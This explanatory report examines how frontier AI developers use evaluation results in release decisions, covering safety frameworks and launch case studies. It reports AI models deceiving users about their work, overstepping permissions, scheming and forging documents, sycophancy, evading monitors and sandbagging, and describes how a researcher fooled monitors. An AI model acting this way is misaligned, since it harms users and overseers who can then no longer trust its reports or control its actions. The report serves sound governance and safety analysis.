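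Concern for reputation can lead a developer to test more or to test less. Testing can help a company avoid an embarrassing public failure, but published results can also embarrass it, so it may prefer not to look for problems it would then have to report in its system card.

Training gives developers their steadiest reason to fund evaluation. They can't tell whether a change has improved a model unless they measure it, so they routinely test checkpoint after checkpoint on coding, mathematics and whatever else they are trying to improve. Training gives them less reason to test for abilities that nobody is trying to sell, such as helping with a weapon. Repeated use also makes a test less informative, because a developer that keeps choosing the checkpoint with the best score will end up with a model that suits the test, and the training team has no need to pay for new questions.

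## How are results supposed to decide a release?

The largest developers have written policies on dangerous abilities. In these policies, a developer lists the abilities it will watch for and sets a threshold for each. It runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a threshold, promises safeguards for any model above one, and makes someone responsible for signing off. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists conditions for halting development and an intention to elicit a model's full abilities.

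OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the laboratory work itself once connected to the equipment. OpenAI runs automated tests before a release and decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

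Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model can reach a dangerous level between two full assessments. Suppose the dangerous level corresponds to 80 points on a test, and models usually gain ten points between assessments. An alert at 70 would usually give enough warning, but a model that jumped from 65 to 85 would pass both marks between assessments. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold, but dropped the number in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support precise predictions, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

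### Who signs off

The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report | Not named |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
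| Who can overrule | The board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a veto only if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Not named |
| If a test is inconclusive | The group can ask for deeper testing, including by outside experts | No fixed rule; the Risk Report must explain the reasoning | Further analysis, with experts as needed |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The group tries to recommend the least disruptive measures that would still reduce the risk.

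Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. The board and the Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, normally receive it after the two executives approve it. At least 200 employees see the full version, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must also make sure that the work has enough resources, a duty OpenAI gives to its leadership. Neither company now specifies an amount, but Anthropic's earlier testing method set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. The 2024 revision replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort that likely attackers would make. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

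Google DeepMind's policy is the least detailed of the three on decisions, since it does not identify who makes them or who could overrule them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, calls the latest version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

### Ruling an ability out

A failed test may reflect weak elicitation rather than a missing ability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can plan a serious cyberattack. If it can, their test has a 60% chance of revealing this, and the test never gives a false alarm. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is:

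(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = about 15%

If a more thorough test that would reveal the ability 95% of the time finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2%. A developer could truthfully report finding no evidence of the ability after either test, but only the more thorough one comes close to ruling it out.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under this rule, a developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards has to pay for tests good enough to remove the doubt. If uncertain results counted as safe instead, it could avoid the safeguards by testing less.

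In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, so it applied the stricter default. It paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security rules. The 2025 framework requires more for a Critical model. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. Whether OpenAI followed its policy therefore depends on whether the security rules it introduced in August count as the missing standard.

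Some tests can rule a danger out but cannot confirm it. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a weapon, but answering them all doesn't show that it can, because the work involves much more than basic knowledge. Once models pass such a test, it no longer helps with the decision, and the developer needs a harder test or another kind of argument.

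### Arguing that a model is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires one before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. The main claim might be that customers cannot use the model to make a biological weapon. The developer divides this into smaller claims about refusals, filters and monitoring, then gives evidence for each.

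Suppose tests show that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, that a separate filter blocks 95% of them, and that staff stop 80% of the remaining attempts before they do harm. If these safeguards fail independently, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or once in 1,000. But a trick that gets past the model's refusals may also fool the filter. If the filter blocks only half of the requests that the model fails to refuse, an attempt succeeds once in 100. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this. In a good safety case, the developer has to state and defend the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, so a reviewer knows to ask for a test of them together.

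OpenAI's Safeguards Reports have a partly similar structure, matching each route to severe harm with safeguards and describing how well those safeguards work. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 version's sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic used to list specific safeguards for each level of model ability. It found the lists too rigid and now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. This approach suits a field where methods change quickly, but outsiders can check a list more easily than they can judge an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

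### If a rival is less careful

All three developers allow themselves to consider rivals' models. If a terrorist can already use one company's unguarded model, strict safeguards on another company's equally capable model may prevent little harm.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind treats rivals' models as one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without OpenAI's conditions. If Anthropic relies on an argument about rivals' models when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish its analysis of the competition.

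OpenAI's conditions would prevent it from becoming the least careful company, but if every company had the same rule, they could all still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The argument also depends on how closely the models match, because if the rival's model is slightly weaker or harder to obtain, strict safeguards on the better one could still prevent a lot of harm.

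### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if other companies did not. It now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

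Anthropic's reason is the prisoner's dilemma that makes developers hurry. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. It will wait for a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also wait until its safeguards match its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Neither promise applies in a close race with a company whose safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but its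 policy does not require it to.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A company that promises to stop even if its rivals don't, then breaks that promise when one catches up, has misled everyone who relied on it. A conditional promise can also help solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each company can agree to wait if the other does. But each must be able to check what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether its conditions hold.

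The change also weakens evaluators' position. Under the old policy, work had to stop if they found that a model had crossed a threshold and the safeguards were not ready. Now that finding goes into an assessment of risks and benefits, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision.

### When tests no longer settle the matter

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, so as not to rely on those assessments alone. It had already promised such a report for any model clearly more capable than Claude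 Opus 4.5.

The subjective judgments of researchers who work with a model every day may be a better guide than any benchmark to whether it could replace a junior colleague. But when a developer surveys its own staff, they may own shares in the company and want the launch to go ahead. Their answers may also depend on what they take "replace" to mean. Nobody knows how often such a survey would miss a real ability, so its result is hard to use in a calculation like the one for the hacking test.

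Anthropic's current threshold for automated research also takes a lot of judgement to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the combined effect of more computing and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

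OpenAI has a comparable measure for Critical self-improvement, which it calls a lagging indicator. A model qualifies if it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A developer that relied on this measure would spend those months without the safeguards that a Critical model is supposed to have during development. OpenAI's other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, could appear earlier, but recognising it would again depend partly on judgement.

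### Use inside the company

Many of these rules take effect at public release, although a developer's own staff may have used the model for weeks by then. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a clever misaligned model to do harm during training or internal tests.

The policies cover internal use unevenly. To prevent misuse, such as help with weapons, Google DeepMind requires adequate refusals, filters and monitoring only before external release. For the risks of automated research, it also requires safeguards before "high-risk" internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability, but not one with High ability in biology or self-improvement. Anthropic must publish an analysis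 within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Staff could therefore use the model for a month after that determination before the public learns of the risks.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. If the new system raises one of its most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, without having to call a meeting first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate controls for each stage. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely in internal use, and adds protection against misuse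 when it releases them.

Earlier checks delay a developer's research as well as its sales. OpenAI reports that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays". A company that hopes to use each model to build the next one therefore has a strong reason to keep internal checks short.

### Accuracy and quality

These policies would not stop the launch of a model that is merely inaccurate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's legal framework has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A chatbot that recommended unsafe doses of paracetamol to a few hundred customers in separate conversations would probably fall outside both.

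For ordinary faults, launches usually depend on regression tests, trials with live users and managers' judgement. In a live trial, a developer might give the old and new versions 100,000 conversations each. If users complain about 4.0% of the old version's conversations and 3.8% of the new version's, the difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±0.17. The new version probably draws fewer complaints, but it may not be more accurate, because many errors go unreported.

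Managers then have to weigh gains against losses. A new model might write better code but refuse more harmless requests, and no standard formula determines how much better the code must be to make up for the extra refusals. Developers rarely publish the minimum scores they require for release. Astra's system card compares the model's HealthBench score with GPT-5.5's, but this comparison does not show how low a score would have delayed the launch.

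The pharmacy chain could set a single limit because its assistant did one job with one main danger. A general chatbot writes poems and answers questions about medicines, and no single error rate suits both. A developer could still publish separate limits for medical, legal and financial answers before testing begins. Customers would then know if it had launched a model that exceeded one of them.

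## What have evaluation results changed in practice?

Release policies leave developers a lot of discretion, so their release decisions are better evidence of how much test results matter. The public record includes one cancelled model, several that developers restricted or delayed, and one update that OpenAI launched despite some testers' doubts and then withdrew. For some other launches, developers published the safety report weeks late or not at all.

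### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but dropped the launch. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model wrote better than OpenAI's earlier ones and could complete more difficult tasks without help. But in internal testing, researchers found that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue without asking for permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

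Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose a user asks an agent to combine 20 company spreadsheets and the agent cannot open one. It uploads that file to a free conversion website without asking, then reports that it combined all 20 as instructed. The upload may have exposed confidential data, and the false report removes the user's best chance of finding out.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why OpenAI cancelled the launch, saying the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on describing its work to users (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The improvement may be connected to the authorisation problem, since a model trained not to give up early may also be less inclined to stop and ask. Jain's statement includes no scores or pass mark, so outsiders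 cannot tell how far the model fell short.

Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release because of safety concerns. It is good evidence that tests of behaviour can stop a launch, even when a model is more capable than the one it would replace. However, OpenAI had other reasons for caution. One of its agents had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, and others had attacked Hugging Face in July. In September Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. Releasing a new model known to overstep its permissions would have been unusually embarrassing. Cancelling was also easier because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

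OpenAI said it would work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one. Cancelling a launch does not by itself stop a company's staff from using the model. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The decision did not end the whole 6.1 series. On October 26 OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra. In the earlier GPT-5.6 series, Terra was the name of a cheaper, less capable model. The addendum covers some of the same kinds of conduct, including whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

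### GPT-6.2 Astra: released with one fault remaining

The next Astra model came out in November, together with a smaller one called GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Its main findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), are that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

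An agent might finish a report without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce such omissions. It also reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces.

OpenAI therefore seems to have dealt with overstepping, but it released a model that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of honest reporting. This could be consistent with cancelling GPT-6.1, because failing to mention a missing file is usually less serious than giving a false account, and may also be less frequent. Readers would need scores for the released model and GPT-6.1 on the same tests to check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

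The tests also showed that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem.

Mowshowitz is also sceptical of the alignment results, and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The system card lends this some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The agent in the earlier example, which broke rules in 10% of real cases but recognised 80% of tests, scored about 2%. A newer model that broke rules in 20% of real cases and recognised 90% of tests would get the same score. Equal scores therefore can't rule out that the newer model behaves worse, though nobody knows whether anything like this happened here.

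GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released publicly after judging that it met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model met the threshold, but doubts that those measures would be enough in the situations where they mattered most.

### Claude Opus 4: repaired, then released with more safeguards

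Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research had tested an early checkpoint and advised against releasing it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. In Apollo's tests, the checkpoint tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour. It concluded that the checkpoint was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever sets up the model, and found that it had accidentally left out some training data meant to prevent this. After further training, Anthropic judged the problem largely gone and released the model. Apollo's published findings concern the early version, so readers have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests for the final one.

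A separate test on biological weapons changed the conditions of the launch. Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards. The test did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed it, but the company could no longer rule that out. It therefore released Opus 4 under its third safety level, which it had never used before. This level added filters for dangerous biological requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

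The advice from Apollo and the result of the biology trial had different effects because training could fix only one of the problems. Developers can train a model not to forge documents, even when it is told to pursue a goal at any cost. They cannot easily remove the model's knowledge of biology without making it less useful to scientists, so they have to control who gets that knowledge.

### Claude Mythos Preview: kept from the public

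In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. Tests had shown that the model could find serious unknown flaws in widely used software and write attacks that exploited them. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws first. The model's system card states that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model from the public. Its leaders chose to do so because they judged from the test results that the risk was too high.

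Anthropic had also tested the model in a new 24-hour review before letting its own staff use it as an agent, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The review missed the model's most worrying behaviours, which appeared only once staff were using it under monitoring. Anthropic plans to repeat and improve the process.

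A day is very little time to look for rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks and the teams ran 3,000 realistic trials, they would have about a 74% chance of never seeing it.

Developers have since regularly restricted the strongest hacking abilities when selling such models. Anthropic did so with Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: released in stages

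Sometimes a government influences the release decision. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 26, 2026). OpenAI expected to make the models generally available within weeks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of these models, did poorly on the test with decoy targets, but that result could not have influenced the June launch, because OpenAI designed the test after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Developers design some tests only because something has already gone wrong, and by then the model that prompted them may be on sale.

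Concerns about hacking slowed the development and release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of such concerns. When OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a malicious page. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results helped persuade OpenAI that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

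OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, only 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating. On August 28, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the early period was meant to let businesses deal with weaknesses in their systems. A few days would be enough to fix some urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to update their software.

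OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

OpenAI launched Astra despite another unfavourable result. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

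OpenAI justified going ahead by pointing out that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The company treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. This argument is reasonable if the alignment tests are accurate, but monitoring is most valuable when they are wrong. A model that was better at hiding bad intentions than its tests suggested could get past both the tests and the monitoring. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

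### Open models: delayed, then cleared

A delay for testing can also end with reassuring results. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 for more safety tests. Anyone can download and alter such a model, and the developer cannot recall it. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the larger of the two models to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might. Even then, the model did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI released both models on August 5.

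The tests in this case changed only the launch date, but they were still worth doing. If the altered model had crossed the threshold, the company could still have withheld the models, which would have been impossible after release.

### The GPT-4o update: launched despite doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. On May 2, OpenAI admitted in a published account that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

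The update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in small live trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

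Training caused part of the problem. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Several changes that each seemed helpful together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The live trials then measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the replies. Adding more users to the trials would have made that measurement more precise without revealing the problem.

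OpenAI began the launch on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had recognised that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and live trials looked good.
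- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by experts.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its checks of whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour.
- Some users would be able to try certain updates early and give feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

Blocking every launch that makes a tester uneasy would be impractical. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers are uneasy about 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 updates, they would be uneasy about 30 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so 24% of their warnings would be correct. That is enough to justify pausing a launch to run a specific test. In GPT-4o's case, a modest set of conversations in which users proposed bad ideas would probably have exposed the model's flattery.

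OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model, over deception fits the first of these promises. By then the company also had tests that compared deception in successive models, so the safety team could weigh test results, and not only impressions, against the model's strengths. OpenAI has not said that the GPT-4o episode led to the later decision.

### Launches with missing or late safety reports

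For some models, the public could not see at launch whether safety tests had affected the decision.

| Model | Launch | Safety report | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | A short one in mid-April, with more detail later | The first release was experimental, and the report would come with general availability |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
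| Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 2025 | An adviser to xAI said it had tested for dangerous abilities |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | The GPT-5.4 system card did not cover the Pro version | OpenAI acknowledges no separate card for it |

Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone in the Gemini app, including non-paying users, within days of the launch, which weakens its explanation. Calling a model experimental warns users to expect faults, but it does not reduce the number of people those faults can affect. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking a pledge, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to be open about its safety testing. Google said it had tested the model and was meeting its commitments.

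OpenAI's reason for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1 applies better to tests of dangerous abilities than to tests of behaviour. If a stronger model cannot help a novice make a weapon, a weaker one probably cannot either. But a less capable model can still handle refusals worse or follow instructions in unexpected ways. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o.

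The six-week wait for a report on Grok 4 was especially awkward for xAI because, a day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler on the social network X. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching the new model without a report. The adviser's statement suggests that xAI had done at least some testing, but customers had no results to examine when deciding whether to use the model.

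The gap for GPT-5.4 Pro is narrower, since OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Pro version uses more computing on each question, which can raise scores considerably, as in AISI's experiments. Results for the standard version may therefore understate what the Pro version can do, although a developer could argue that extra computing is a small enough difference for the existing card to cover most of what matters.

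A missing report does not prove that a developer skipped the tests or ignored the results. A late report can be accurate and detailed, but a developer that publishes weeks after launch already knows which faults the public has noticed and can choose what to emphasise accordingly. Publishing on launch day removes that advantage, though the developer still decides which tests to include.

### What the record can prove

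Test results stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the developer of GPT-4o released an update to it despite its testers' concerns. These two cases don't show how often either outcome occurs. Measuring that would require knowing about every model that a developer considered releasing, and developers seldom announce the ones they abandon.

OpenAI dropped a model called Arrakis in 2023, for example, and the public learned of it only because a news outlet, The Information, found out. Fortune (2023) reported that Arrakis was supposed to make ChatGPT cheaper to run but had not met expectations, so it failed on efficiency rather than safety. Companies may have cancelled other models for either reason without announcing it, and the reasons may be hard to separate because a model can be both unsafe and expensive.

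Repairs are even harder to see. Suppose two developers each prepare 40 models, 12 of which have a serious fault. The first developer finds ten of its faulty models through testing. It repairs nine during training, cancels the tenth and announces the cancellation. The second developer tests far less and finds one faulty model. It cancels that model and announces the cancellation.

| | First developer | Second developer |
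|---|---|---|
| Models launched | 39 | 39 |
| Cancellations announced | 1 | 1 |
| Models changed or stopped because of tests | 10 | 1 |
| Faulty models launched | 2 | 11 |

The first two rows are public and are the same for both developers. An outsider who saw only those rows would conclude that tests had affected one model in 40 at each developer. That is right for the second developer, but the true figure for the first is ten times as high.

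Failures after launch can reveal part of the difference. If each faulty model has an independent 30% chance of causing a public failure, the first developer has a 49% chance of avoiding any, and the second has a 2% chance. Public failures are most revealing when users can recognise the fault. Millions of people could notice GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI published its account after users complained. If testers had raised doubts about the model's willingness to help with a weapon and managers had overruled them, ordinary users would probably never have found out.

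Developers also choose which unfavourable results to publish. The public knows that Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic chose to publish the advice. A company that fixed the same problem without disclosing it would appear to have had fewer problems. The number of embarrassing findings in a developer's system cards therefore partly reflects its candour, and ranking companies by that number would give them a reason to disclose less.

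Even a well-documented decision can have several causes. A company may restrict a model because it is dangerous, because it is too expensive to offer to everyone, or because officials have asked it to. GPT-5.6 began with a limited preview at the US government's request, although OpenAI described the model's safeguards as the strongest it had built. The other cases lack such a clear statement of who asked for what, and developers have an interest in attributing a decision to safety even when they also had other reasons.

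## Can outside evaluators and legal duties make up the shortfall?

Developers decide which bad results to publish and how long outsiders may look for more. Outside evaluators could weaken that control by publishing their own findings. They could also run tests that a developer has not set aside the staff or time to run. At present there are few outside evaluators, and they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them.

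### Small teams with borrowed access

In the sharply critical essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says METR has about 35 employees and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. METR depends mainly on donations. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million in funding through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. Anthropic spent that much on research and development every eight hours in the first half of 2026.

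Britain put £100 million into the government taskforce that became AISI in 2023, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the government institute now called CAISI. Both were starting sums, not current annual budgets. Apollo Research is about to place six people inside OpenAI for four months.

METR's recent assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The budget worked out earlier for testing a single leading model assumed 120 person-weeks for the evaluators alone. METR needed so few people because it mostly relied on about 15 interviews and data that Anthropic had already collected. A team of this size can check a developer's testing but can't do that testing in the developer's place.

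Good access lets a small team run tests that nobody without it could attempt. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack, so a current model would find such an attack much harder.

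But an evaluator that offends a developer may lose this access, and AISI and CAISI also rely on developers' cooperation. This dependence makes reassuring findings less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an evaluator with no fear of losing access would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 20% of the time. If it calls the model safe, the chance of danger falls to about 5%. If fear of losing access led the evaluator to call dangerous models safe half the time, the same verdict would leave a chance of about 12%.

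### Working inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

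Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic let the team in mainly because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information could help criminals or competitors. An evaluator who has seen that information can publish a reasoned conclusion without revealing it.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have company computers, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It argues that architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment, and that leaking it to a rival the evaluators also visit would do a lot of damage. Anthropic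 encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and so far only METR is in the third.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Anything, except that Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand; the evaluator can say publicly whether they were justified |
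| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | The same as in tier 2 |

Anthropic cannot veto a tier 3 publication, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a redactable category. A determined company could therefore still remove an awkward detail by classifying it as confidential. Readers would then have to rely on METR to object.

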